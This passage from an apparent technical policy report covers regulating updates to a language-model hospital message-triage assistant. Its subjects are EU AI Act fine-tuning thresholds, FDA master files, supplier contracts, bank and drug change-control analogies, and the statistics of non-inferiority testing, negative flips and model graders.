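Responsibility for the model can shift if the customer modifies it. When the message company fine-tunes its supplier's model, the result might count as a new general-purpose model with the company as its provider. The AI Act does not specify when this happens, so the European Commission covered it in guidelines in 2025. Under the main rule, as summarised by the law firm Orrick, the customer becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most powerful models).

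The guidelines use computing power as an indicator of significant change, which the Commission expects when a modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The customer must then meet a provider's duties, but only for its modification. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified one does too, and the customer must also notify the Commission and meet the stricter duties for such models.

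Customers often cannot find out how much computing power the supplier used. If they cannot estimate it either, the guidelines set a fallback threshold of a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

The hospital assistant shows how high these thresholds are. Suppose its base model has 70 billion weights and its supplier trained it on 15 trillion tokens. If each of the company's 20,000 training examples comes to about 1,000 tokens, the fine-tuning run uses 20 million. A standard estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for every token:

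*original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations*

*fine-tuning: 6 × 70 billion × 20 million = 8.4 × 10¹⁸ operations*

The threshold is a third of the first figure, or 2.1 × 10²⁴, which is 250,000 times the size of the run. The lower fallback threshold would still be about 4,000 times the size of the run. Orrick warns that the guidelines do not specify whether successive modifications add up, and advises customers to keep a running total. The total would hardly matter for this company, which would take 62,500 years to reach the threshold at four runs a year.

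Yet a run of this size can change behaviour a great deal. The clinical model in *SafeTune*, for example, lost about a third of its refusals. Endal and colleagues also object to the compute test because modifications that use little computing power can significantly alter a model's risks. They add that customers may struggle to estimate the computing power without the supplier's help. Critics raised both problems when the Commission consulted on the guidelines, and its AI Office acknowledged them.

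The test also leaves a gap for modifications below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider probably stays responsible for documenting the modified model, unless the customer markets that model under its own name. But as with a modified system, the customer has no duty to tell the provider what it changed. This is less of a problem when the customer fine-tunes the model on the supplier's computers, because the supplier then at least has the training file.

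With a compute test, a company can calculate before training whether its modification would count as significant, and thousands of small firms can stop worrying about duties meant for the developers of large models. A test based on behaviour would be much harder to apply, because it would have to define a significant change in a model with countless possible uses, and every customer that fine-tuned a model would have to run it. Compute is only an indicator, so the Commission can still treat a modification that uses little compute as significant if it changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

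The compute test seems a reasonable way to decide who must document a general-purpose model. It would be a poor way to decide whether a product has become less safe, but the Act does not use it for that. The rules on high-risk systems apply to the message assistant however little computing power the update needs. The danger is that a company will see that it is far below the threshold and conclude that its update is minor. Endal and colleagues describe a more careful IT firm, which sold chatbots built on GPT-4 with its own prompts and documents. It decided that it was not a model provider but kept technical documentation anyway.

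### Question 24 and the proposed master file

In Question 24 of its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how device makers should detect and respond to updates by the developer of a third-party foundation model. According to Covington, the agency mentions contracts and technical controls as possible mechanisms. The FDA has left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out any of the paper's ideas.

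The paper also suggests a *Foundation Model Device Master File*. A model's supplier would voluntarily send the FDA confidential information about the model, and device makers could refer to the file in their own applications with the supplier's permission. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compared this to drug regulation, where the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA what the capsule contains without telling the drug company that buys it. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) says a file might include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results for different patient groups, and the supplier's commitments on updates. Having a file would not mean that the FDA had approved the model for any medical use.

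A master file would help the FDA's reviewers more than it would help the message company, which has to notice updates but could not read the file. The file would also describe one version of the model, so each update would make it less accurate until the supplier revised it. The commitments on updates are the most useful item on the list, and would be more useful in a contract that the company could enforce.

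Suppliers may not take part. In its next question, number 25, the FDA concedes that they have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks openness could help a supplier stand out, because customers would find it easier to get their devices cleared. That may persuade a supplier that wants medical business, but for one that earns little from medical devices, the extra sales might not justify the work or the risk of revealing trade secrets to an agency.

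The technology trade group CTA (2025) asked the FDA in April 2025 to explain what it expects from devices built on someone else's general-purpose model. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include model suppliers, device makers and health systems, responded to the 2026 paper by asking the agency to judge devices on how well they perform specific clinical tasks. Under that approach, a device maker could repeat its tests after a supplier's update without knowing what had changed inside the model, but it would still need to be told about the update or detect it.

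### What the contract should contain

Until regulators settle these questions, the message company's main protection is its contract with the supplier. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 25(4) of the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers on information and technical access. Hall Render recommends that buyers look at versioning, update notices, audit rights, service commitments, incident response and contingency plans. For the message assistant, the contract might cover these topics with the following terms.

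| Term | What the message company should ask for |
|---|---|
| Fixed version | A dated version of the model, with no change to its weights, filters or hidden instructions without notice. |
| Notice of changes | Advance warning of any change that could alter outputs, including changes to the software and hardware that run the model. Emergency security fixes can come first, with notice the same day. |
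| Retirement | At least nine months' notice: three to test a replacement, three or more for a regulator's decision, and the rest for delays and installation at hospitals. |
| Overlap | Access to the old and new versions at the same time, so that the company can compare them on the same messages and go back if necessary. |
| Monitoring | Permission to run automated tests at any hour, and access to token probabilities where the model can supply them. |
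| Incidents | A report within 24 hours of any fault that affected outputs, with start and end times, so that hospitals can find the messages it may have mislabelled. |
| Evidence for regulators | Documents on the model's limits and known failures, permission to cite any master file, and a right to audit the supplier's record of changes. |

The supplier will have demands too. Orrick advises model providers to require customers to report any fine-tuning promptly, limit the kinds they may do, and make them cover fines that result from their breaches. The company should make sure these limits still allow the retraining in its change control plan.

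A small company may have too little bargaining power to get all of this from a large supplier. It could instead use a model whose weights it can download and run on its own computers. The supplier then couldn't change that copy without telling the company or switch it off, but the company would have to host the model, secure it and fix any faults itself. The company could also keep a second supplier's model in reserve, but that model would need its own tests and authorisation before the first one became unavailable.

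## How banking, drug manufacturing and other regimes handle changes

Bank supervisors and drug regulators were handling changes to approved products long before language models were sold. Their rules differ mainly in who must be told about a change and when. Some regulators require approval first, others accept notice before or after the change, and the US guidance on bank models does not call for banks to report changes.

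### Credit-risk models at EU banks

A bank needs capital, money from its owners that absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Riskier loans require more capital. EU law lets a bank estimate this risk with its own models if its supervisor permits it. The estimates feed into a total called the bank's *risk-weighted exposure*, and the bank must hold a percentage of that total as capital. A model change that lowers the total lets the bank hold less capital, so supervisors have good reason to examine the change.

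*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes into three levels. In March 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for EU banks, completed a revision that keeps the three levels but moves many changes to a lower one. The revision becomes law only if the European Commission adopts it. The levels below come from the EBA's *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026).

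| What the bank must do | Which changes |
|---|---|
| Get permission first | Those that lower risk-weighted exposure by at least 1.5% for the whole banking group or 15% for the loans the model covers, and a short list of fundamental changes |
| Give two months' notice | Those that lower it by at least 5% for the loans the model covers, and a longer list of other changes |
| Report afterwards, at least once a year | All others |

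Suppose a bank has €400 billion of risk-weighted exposure, €20 billion of it calculated by its mortgage model. If retraining the model lowers the €20 billion to €18.4 billion, the drop is 8% for the mortgages but only 0.4% for the bank, so the bank needs to give only two months' notice, during which the supervisor can object. A drop to €16.8 billion would be 16%, and the bank would need permission. If the figure rose, neither threshold would apply, because the bank would have to hold more capital.

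A total in euros can stay the same even when a retrained model has got worse, because the model might rate some risky borrowers as safe and some safe ones as risky. The message assistant's candidate had a similar problem, as it did better on routine messages but missed more of the urgent ones. The draft covers this by also requiring permission when a change fundamentally alters how the model ranks borrowers or spreads them across its risk grades. But each bank sets its own measure of "fundamental", which makes this protection weaker than the fixed percentages.

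Some changes need permission regardless of their effect on the total. One is switching between broad types of model, such as from a simple formula to a neural network, because the new model may be much harder to interpret and challenge. Retraining a model on new data counts as a change even if the method stays the same, but running an unchanged model on new borrowers does not. A bank generally needs permission to use an existing model for a new kind of loan unless it can show that the model's data also represent those loans.

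The EBA (2026) said it had cut the number of changes needing permission because supervisors received so many applications. Approvals were slow, so banks had to wait to fix known deficiencies. The longer report adds that the applications left supervisors less capacity to investigate their own concerns. This is the regulators' own account rather than a measurement, but they had ten years of experience with the system. Their experience suggests that a regulator who reviews every update will have less time to look for models that have already gone wrong.

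The draft also stops banks from avoiding a threshold by splitting a change into pieces. If a bank lowered the figure for one model by 4.5% four times, each reduction would be under 5%, but together they would come to about 17%. If the reductions were parts of the same change, the bank would have to add them up and ask for permission. It may assess the stages separately only if it spreads them over more than a year under a plan it has reported to the supervisor. When a bank is unsure which level a change belongs to, it must choose the stricter one.

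Changes to a bank's own checks on its models are treated similarly. The bank must give notice before it makes the checks clearly more lenient by dropping a test or lowering a pass mark, but it can report a tightening afterwards.

### Model guidance in the US and the UK

Besides calculating capital, banks use models for tasks such as detecting fraud and setting prices. From 2011, US guidance known as SR 11-7 covered all these uses, advising banks to validate their models and have independent experts challenge them. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced it. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It says that banks generally validate a model before first using it, then revalidate it at intervals that depend partly on how often and how much it changes.

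A bank that ignores the guidance will not face "supervisory criticism" for that alone, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. Even without this exclusion, the guidance would have fitted these systems badly, because it defines a model as something that turns data into "quantitative estimates", which does not cover text such as a letter to a customer.

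The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled this gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. It mainly covers generative systems and agents, which the OCC (2026) calls "super intelligence", following a presidential order that renamed AI. A bank may reassess each use of AI after a material change and update its record of what the system is allowed to do, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary. The framework sets no new expectations for banks, so these steps are optional. Its most useful idea is to judge risk by the consequences of failure rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

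The UK's model risk principles for banks can cover generative models, because they count a system as a model even if its output is qualitative, such as text. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023, and the principles took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks that have permission to calculate capital with their own models. Breeden and Woods (2026), two deputy governors of the Bank of England, told government ministers that the principles apply to any technology and deliberately include factors relevant to AI.

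It is less clear whether the principles are enough. The Bank of England (2025) asked banks this at a meeting in October 2025, and Breeden and Woods said the regulator intended to build on the principles in 2026. According to iason's *Model Risk* (2026), a consultancy's summary of an Alan Turing Institute report, the British principles and SR 11-7 have to be adapted for generative AI because suppliers host the models, the outputs are qualitative, and the systems around the models keep changing.

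According to KPMG (2023), the PRA expects banks with models that recalibrate automatically to assess the sum of these adjustments over a long enough period to see whether someone needs to intervene. This expectation already suits generative AI products.

### Planned changes in drug manufacturing

A drug company that changes its factory or its recipe may also change the drug. US rules divide manufacturing changes into levels much like those for EU banks. For a major change, the company needs the FDA's approval before it sells the drug made the new way. For a moderate change, it usually notifies the FDA and waits 30 days, although it can make some changes at once. It reports minor changes once a year.

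A company can often move a planned change to a lower level by agreeing on the tests with the regulator first. The FDA's drug rules have allowed this since at least 2004, long before Congress created change control plans for medical devices. The international version is the *post-approval change management protocol*. It appears in the Q12 guideline, which the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body of drug regulators and industry groups, completed in November 2019.

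Suppose a company wants to make a tablet at a second factory. It writes a protocol that describes the change and its risks, the tests it will run on tablets from the new factory, and the results they must reach. Once the regulator approves the protocol, the company makes the tablets and tests them. If they pass, it reports the results through the type of submission set in the protocol, for example a notification instead of a full application. If they fail, it cannot use the protocol to make the change.

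This company sends its results to the regulator, whereas the maker of a device with a change control plan only has to keep them on file. The message company could easily send the FDA a short summary with each release. The agency could then notice that one candidate had passed only on the third attempt, or that the number of missed urgent messages was slowly rising.

Q12 also asks companies to propose a list of *established conditions*, the manufacturing details needed to assure the drug's quality. A company must report changes to these or get approval for them, but it manages other changes under its own quality system. The message assistant's list might include the base model, the retraining settings and the definition of "urgent" in the prompt, but not the screen colours.

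A language model is more like a biological medicine, such as an antibody produced by living cells, than an ordinary tablet. A chemist can measure most of what matters about a tablet, such as its strength and purity, but nobody can do the same for a language model. Biological molecules are also too complex to describe completely, and a small change in how the company makes them can have effects that a single test would miss. ICH's Q5E guideline of 2004 therefore does not require the old and new versions to be identical, but recommends a broad set of laboratory tests and, if these leave doubts about safety or effectiveness, studies in animals or people. By analogy, the message company would run its automated tests on every candidate and add a study with clinicians when the results were hard to interpret.

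### The EU's draft rules on AI in drug factories

In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft Annex 22 to its guide on good manufacturing practice, covering AI in the production of medicines. The Commission took comments until October 2025, and the final wording may differ.

The draft is stricter than any of the banking rules. For critical tasks, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it accepts only models that do not learn while in use and always give the same output for the same input. It says companies should not use generative AI or continually learning models for these tasks. They can use a generative model for other work if a qualified person is responsible for making sure its output is suitable.

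Before a company uses a permitted model, it must put the model under change control. After any change to the model, the system around it or the manufacturing process, the company must consider whether to retest the model, and must justify any decision not to retest. This includes changes to the physical objects the model examines, so a new cap design could be a reason to retest a model that inspects bottles.

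If a regulator applied the same approach to the message assistant, a language model could not set the urgency label but might still be allowed to draft replies for clinicians to check. The company could use a small conventional classifier for the labels instead. That would avoid many of the difficulties with updates, but patients would be worse off if the language model was better at recognising emergencies.

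### Vehicles, and medical devices in other countries

UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, requires vehicle makers to have an approved system for managing software updates. The maker assesses whether an update affects anything the vehicle's approval covers, such as braking. If it does, the maker must go to the approval authority before releasing the update. The regulation also provides for identification numbers that link a vehicle's software to its approvals. Inspectors can read these numbers from the vehicle.

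A similar number would let a hospital check that it was running the approved version of the message assistant. But the number would also have to cover the supplier's model, the prompt and the documents, because these can change without any visible change to the company's own code (Zhou, 2026, *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*).

Several other countries have introduced or prepared rules for planned changes to medical devices. Japan was early, starting its IDATEN system in September 2020. Once the authorities confirm a maker's plan for future changes, the maker can make those changes by notifying the authorities instead of applying for approval each time. Health Canada's guidance on machine-learning devices, finalised in February 2025, lets a maker include a change control plan in its licence application. Once Health Canada authorises the plan, the maker can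 make the listed changes without applying to amend the licence.

The UK regulator, the MHRA, agreed five principles for such plans with the FDA and Health Canada in October 2023. The principles, which are not law, call for plans that are focused, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and designed for the product's whole life. In October 2026 US and British officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. South Korea's separate law on digital medical products took effect in January 2025, and the country issued guidance on approving generative AI devices the same month. A company that wants to retrain a model regularly in South Korea should ask the ministry early which changes it will accept in advance.

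### Which features would suit generative models

| Regime | Who must hear of a change, and when | Position on generative models |
|---|---|---|
| EU bank credit models (2026 draft) | The supervisor: before, with permission or two months' notice, or afterwards | No separate category, but a switch to a neural network needs permission |
| US bank model guidance (2026) | No duty to tell a regulator | Excluded; a separate framework for examiners sets no new expectations |
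| UK bank model principles (in effect since 2024) | The bank's own reviewers | Can be covered |
| Drug protocols under ICH Q12 (2019) | The regulator: once to approve the tests, and again with the results | Not written for AI |
| EU Annex 22 (2025 draft) | The factory's own quality staff, who decide whether to retest | Not for critical tasks |
| UN Regulation 156 (2021) | The approval authority, before release, if the update affects an approval | Covers vehicle software in general |
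| Devices in Japan (2020) and Canada (2025) | The regulator: in advance, through a plan; Japan also requires notification of each change | Not written specifically for them |
| Devices in the UK | Principles for plans agreed in 2023 | Under discussion |
| Devices in South Korea | Separate law on digital products since 2025 | Separate guidance since 2025 |

Most of the procedural rules for EU banks would work for a generative product, because they do not depend on what the model produces. The message company could add related updates together, choose the stricter level when in doubt, and give notice before it weakened a test. The EBA also wants a bank's internal validation staff to check how the bank has classified a change. The same check would help at the message company, because the team that trained the candidate has an interest in calling it minor.

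The percentages would be harder to copy. They work because every credit model, however a bank builds it, contributes to the same total in euros. The assistant's urgency labels come closest to this, since anyone can count them. A regulator could require permission if a candidate missed more urgent messages than the incumbent, advance notice if it changed more than 5% of all labels, and a later report for anything else. (The 5% is only an illustration.)

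Draft replies have no equivalent total. Clinicians could score a sample, but a sample with a good average score might still include a dangerous reply, and two companies' scores would not be comparable if they used different clinicians. For text, a regulator would probably have to use a cruder method and classify updates by what the company altered, as the EBA does with its list of fundamental changes. Since even a short fine-tuning run can have wide side effects, a sensible list would require at least advance notice for any new weights.

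## Designing the test an update must pass

Whichever regulator is notified, someone has to compare the updated version with the current one and decide whether the update is good enough. The same update can pass or fail depending on how many messages the company tests, what rule it uses to decide, and who grades the answers.

Suppose the supplier is retiring the hospital assistant's base model. The company fine-tunes the successor on the same 20,000 messages to produce the new candidate. It only has to show that the candidate is not noticeably worse than the incumbent.

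### What may not get worse

The company should list what it wants to protect before it runs any tests. Zhou's January 2026 test framework for language models in regulated software lists six kinds of risk to start from: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after a change, and deliberate misuse. It suggests tests for each. For privacy, testers plant fictitious patient identifiers in the documents and see whether the model repeats them. For bias, they write pairs of prompts that differ only in the patient's age, sex or ethnicity.

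The framework sets no pass marks, and Zhou has not yet evaluated it across several organisations. It is a good checklist, but there is no evidence so far that using it prevents failures.

The list also has to be short, because every extra requirement takes more test cases and gives a good candidate another chance to fail by bad luck. For the message assistant, the company might measure how accurately it labels urgency overall, what share of urgent messages it catches, how often it refuses dangerous requests, and how often it writes seriously harmful drafts.

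### A frozen test set

Zhou recommends a *frozen regression suite*, a fixed set of cases that the company reruns whenever it changes the model, the prompts or the document search, or makes a major update to the documents. It should include failures the company has seen before. A minor change to a prompt might need only part of the suite. "Frozen" means that nobody edits the cases or the correct answers after seeing how a candidate did. (A company can't keep using one set for ever, for reasons the next section covers.)

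A random sample of recent messages gives the best estimate of overall accuracy, but contains few urgent ones. The company can add urgent messages from its archive, as long as it gives them less weight when calculating overall accuracy.

Test cases must also stay out of the training data. A new base model may have seen public medical test questions during its original training, a problem *LiveMedBench* (2026) is designed to avoid. The company's own messages can cause a similar problem. Patients often write several times about one complaint, so the candidate might be trained on a patient's first message and tested on the follow-up. Taking test messages from other hospitals, as the draft plan does, prevents most of this. The company should also use test messages dated later than the training messages and search both sets for near-copies. If the model is hosted, the contract should forbid the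 supplier from training on the test messages.

Several messages from one patient are less informative than the same number from different patients. If each patient contributes *k* messages, and the results for one patient's messages have a correlation of *r*, the company needs 1 + (*k* − 1)*r* times as many messages as it would if each came from a different patient. With five messages per patient and a correlation of 0.2, that is 1.8 times as many. Ignoring this makes a test look more precise than it is. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that a public leaderboard's test was too small to reliably separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs among its top ten models. When he allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject, the number rose to six.

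### Choosing the margins

The *non-inferiority margin* is a medical judgement, and it helps to express it as a number of messages rather than a percentage. A health system as busy as Stanford's handles about 82,000 message threads a month. If 8.2% of them were urgent, the 3-point margin in the company's draft FDA plan would allow an updated model to put about 200 more urgent messages a month in the wrong queue, which some hospitals might find unacceptable.

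Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases the test needs. The company therefore has to set the margin before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to choose one that the candidate happens to meet.

### Running both versions on the same cases

Suppose the company runs both versions on the same 1,000 messages, and each labels 920 of them correctly.

| Out of 1,000 messages (invented figures) | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
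|---|---|---|
| Incumbent right | 880 | 40 |
| Incumbent wrong | 40 | 40 |

Both versions score 92%, but the new one gets 40 messages wrong that the old one got right (negative flips), and 40 right that the old one got wrong. Two versions that made the same 80 mistakes would also score 92% each, so average scores cannot distinguish an update that changed no outcomes from one that changed 80.

Only the flips affect the difference between the versions. If *g* is the number of messages gained, *l* the number lost and *n* the total, the estimated difference and its standard error (the typical size of its random error) are

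*d = (g − l) / n*

*SE = √[((g + l) / n − d²) / n]*

Here *d* is zero and the standard error is √(0.08 / 1,000), or 0.89 percentage points. The 95% interval, *d* ± 1.96 × *SE*, extends about 1.75 points either side of zero, so the candidate could be that much worse or better than the incumbent.

To show that the candidate is less than 1 point worse, the company needs more messages. The usual formula is

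*n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × f / m²*

where *f* is the share of messages that flip in either direction and *m* is the margin. The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a candidate that is a full point worse to 5%. The 0.842 gives a candidate that is truly as good as the incumbent an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% *power*. With 8% flips and a 1-point margin, the answer is about 4,900 messages.

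If the company tested each version on different messages, it would lose the benefit of comparing like with like. It would then need, for each version,

*n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 / m²*

or about 9,100 messages. That makes 18,200 messages for physicians to label instead of 4,900. The saving is typical. Across 40 pairs of models on another public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired design needed a median of 2.15 times fewer cases per model. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) had already recommended analysing differences question by question.

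A reviewer should recalculate the company's figure, because it is easy to get wrong. In Kotawala's example, the right answer is 1,028 cases, but a natural shortcut with three common formulas or calculators gives 515.

### What negative flips reveal

Flips are common in real updates. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 test items. They ran each item 50 times on each model to separate real changes from chance, and counted an item as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on hard mathematics rose 7.3 points, but 6% of the problems got reliably worse. On an instruction-following test, the score rose 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the items got worse.

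These rates are probably higher than they would be for most products, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were often inconsistent. But small changes to a model can also cause many flips. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) studied models that engineers had compressed to make them cheaper to run. With some compression methods, up to 13.6% of the answers flipped, even though accuracy hardly changed.

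Even when the gains and losses cancel out, flips matter if, as in the earlier example, the lost messages are urgent and the gained ones are routine. They also matter because staff learn where a tool tends to go wrong and check it more carefully there, so after the update they may be checking in the wrong places.

Still, a rule against any negative flips would block nearly every update, including very good ones. A more sensible approach is to set margins on the totals and have a clinician read the list of flips. If many of them involve chest pain, say, the company has found a problem that no margin covered.

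The company can't save effort by testing only the messages most likely to flip. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict flips from signals such as the model's confidence and how far its internal activity had shifted, but the best signal depended on the task and the pair of models. One flip they report was on a question that seems hard to pick out in advance. Asked about the loudest animal on Earth, an older model correctly answered the blue whale, and its successor answered the howler monkey.

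Sheng and Lu define the *negative flip rate* as a share of the answers the old model got right, so the message assistant's rate is 40 out of 920, or 4.3%. Others divide by all cases, which would give 4%, so a plan should state which denominator it uses.

Developers can reduce flips during training. *MUSCLE* (2024) describes a method that cut them by up to 40% for some updates, but by only 1–5% in classification tasks where the new model was much better than the old one.

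### The rule for deciding

Many teams release an update unless the test shows a statistically significant loss. Under this rule, a smaller test makes a worse update more likely to pass. Suppose a candidate is truly 2 points worse than the incumbent, with the same 8% of flips. It would pass about 28% of the time in a test with 1,000 messages, and about 74% of the time with 200. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a similar warning about tests of 200 items, where "no significant difference" establishes very little.

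A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The company releases the candidate only if

*d − 1.645 × SE ≥ −m*

so that even a pessimistic estimate of the loss stays within the margin. The candidate that is 2 points worse would then pass less than 2% of the time with either number of messages. A small test now hurts the company instead of helping it. With 1,000 messages and a 1-point margin, a candidate that tied exactly with the incumbent would fail, and one that is truly just as good would pass only about 30% of the time.

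Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated both rules in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. Their candidate improved 31 groups of cases but lost 2.2 points in the 32nd, where the allowed loss was 2. The rule that blocked only proven harm released it in 99.7% of trials, and the non-inferiority rule released it in 2.6%. The 99.7% is less alarming than it looks, since few people who had agreed to accept a loss of 2 points would worry about 2.2. But the calculation for the message assistant shows that the problem remains when the harm is larger.

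Under the procedure, the company chooses one candidate update using separate data, freezes it, tests it once, and keeps the current version if the candidate fails. Testing 100 harmful candidates and releasing any that passed instead let a harmful one reach users in 97.5% of trials.

This caution may also cause good updates to fail. When Zhang and colleagues tried the procedure on real models that recognise handwritten digits, it kept the existing model every time because the tests were too small.

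### Rare harms

Margins do not work well for seriously harmful drafts, because a good model writes very few of them. If physicians find none among *n* random drafts, the upper limit on their rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*, the same formula used earlier for training runs that all pass. With none in 3,000 drafts, the rate could therefore still be as high as 0.1%, or about 80 harmful drafts a month at Stanford's volume. With none in the 300 drafts in the company's plan, it could be as high as 1%.

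A rule that one harmful draft stops the release can also be too strict. If the incumbent writes one such draft in every 2,000, it would itself fail a test of 3,000 drafts about 78% of the time. The company should have physicians read drafts from both versions without knowing which version wrote them. It should also write messages likely to provoke dangerous advice, since a random sample will contain few.

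The table gives the size of each test, using margins from the draft plan where it has them. The flip rates are guesses, which the company could replace after a small trial.

| What may not get worse | Margin or limit | Share that flips | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency labels, all messages | 1 point | 8% | 4,900 messages |
| Urgent messages caught | 3 points | 10% | 690 urgent messages |
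| Refusals of dangerous requests | 2 points | 5% | 770 requests |
| Seriously harmful drafts | None found | Not used | 3,000 drafts, to rule out a rate above 0.1% |

An update that performs as well as the current version has an 80% chance of meeting each of the three margins. If the results are independent, its chance of meeting all three is about 51%. Raising that chance to 80% would require over 50% more cases.

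### Patient groups

An update can help patients on average and still harm older people, or those who write in Spanish. The obvious response is to compare the versions in every group, but chance differences soon get in the way. If a company checks 20 independent groups for harm, with a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is

*1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%*

even if the update harmed nobody. The usual remedy is to demand stronger evidence of harm from each group, for example by dividing the 5% by 20. This reduces false alarms but makes it easier for a harmful candidate to get through.

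A non-inferiority test for every group avoids this trade-off. Zhang and colleagues point out that the company can keep the 5% level for each group, because a candidate that harms one group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test. But a good candidate now has to pass 20 tests. If each has 80% power and the results are independent, it will pass them all about 1% of the time.

Differences between systems are harder to detect in small groups of test items. *PolyRoute* (2026), which tests how well systems handle requests in 12 languages, has about 26 items in each language. If two systems disagree on a quarter of the items, one would have to beat the other by 34 points for the test to detect the difference reliably by the paper's strict standard.

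In the draft plan for the message assistant, the company promises to stay within 3 points on urgent messages in each patient group, which is too ambitious. To give a good candidate an 80% chance of passing in all five groups, the company would need about 1,250 urgent messages from each group. It would have to search roughly 76,000 messages to find them, nearly a month of Stanford's traffic. An 8-point margin would need only about 180 urgent messages from each group. The company would do better to promise 8 points, and say openly that smaller losses could go unnoticed, than to promise 3 points and test with too few cases.

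### Labelling only the disagreements

Most of the cost of these tests is physicians' time. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a method called DISCERN that reduces the time needed. If both versions give a message the same label, they are either both right or both wrong, so the message contributes nothing to the difference in their accuracy. Physicians therefore need to label only the messages on which the versions disagree.

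DISCERN runs both versions on unlabelled messages and counts the disagreements. If the disagreement rate is demonstrably below the margin, the candidate can't be worse by more than the margin, and it passes without any human labels. Otherwise, physicians label a random sample of the disagreements until the result is clear. The calculation stays valid however often the company checks the results, whereas an ordinary test assumes the company checks only once, at the end.

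Balachandran tested this on 785 pairs of models. Of the harmless updates that could pass, 56% needed no labels. Those with more disagreement needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling everything. In the main experiment, DISCERN raised no false alarms and detected 98.6% of the losses of 2 points or more. However, most of the pairs were simple classifiers, and many of the harmless updates changed almost no answers. The largest language model had 1.4 billion weights, far fewer than the model behind a product like the assistant. New base models will usually disagree more, so the company should expect the method to save less labelling.

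Even so, in the worked example physicians would have to label only about 400 of the 4,900 messages, plus any on which the versions gave different wrong answers. The choice of which messages to label must not depend on what happened afterwards. For example, labelling a message because a patient had complained about it would bias the estimate.

This method measures only the difference between the versions. If both label a message about chest pain "routine", no physician will see it. The company still needs a fully labelled sample now and then to check the accuracy of both versions and estimate how many messages are urgent. DISCERN also does not cover open-ended text that someone has to judge, so it would work for the assistant's labels but not for its draft replies.

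### Answers that vary from run to run

Random variation in a model's answers adds noise to the comparison. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. The company can reduce the noise from varying answers by running each message several times, without asking a physician for another label.

Suppose half of the 8% of flips come from random variation between runs. If the company runs every message *K* times on each version and averages the results, *f* in the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.04/*K*. With five runs, the number of messages needed falls from about 4,900 to about 3,000.

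The company should also compare the incumbent with itself, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. The true difference is zero, so if the test finds a difference, something is wrong with the test. Background variation can be large for long answers. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) processed an unchanged model's requests in different batches, as a busy server might, and the substance of 11–21% of its chat replies changed.

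### Several acceptable answers

Two good replies to a patient may share almost no words, so the company can't judge replies by comparing their text. It needs a *rubric*, a list of what an acceptable reply must and must not contain. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a set of real conversations between patients and physicians, uses three grades. To get full marks, an answer must agree with the physician on the explanation, the next steps and the urgency, include the same warnings, and contain nothing false. An answer that misses one warning can get half marks, and one that conveys dangerously less urgency than the physician's gets none.

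The scoring also has to match how the product uses the answer. When Xu and Wu used strict scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 at following instructions. When they ignored small differences in formatting, the gap was only 0.04 points. The lenient score is the better guide for a draft that a clinician reads, and the strict score is better for an urgency label that software reads. Similarly, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) attributes some apparent failures in judging urgency to the test's multiple-choice format.

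### Language models as graders

Physicians cannot read every draft, so companies often use another language model to grade them. This is fast and cheap, but if the grader makes different mistakes with each version, it can rate the worse version higher. In this invented example, the candidate's bad drafts are more fluent, so the grader mistakes them for good ones more often.

| Draft replies (invented figures) | Incumbent | Candidate |
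|---|---|---|
| Truly acceptable | 92% | 90% |
| Good replies the grader accepts | 95% | 95% |
| Bad replies the grader accepts | 30% | 50% |
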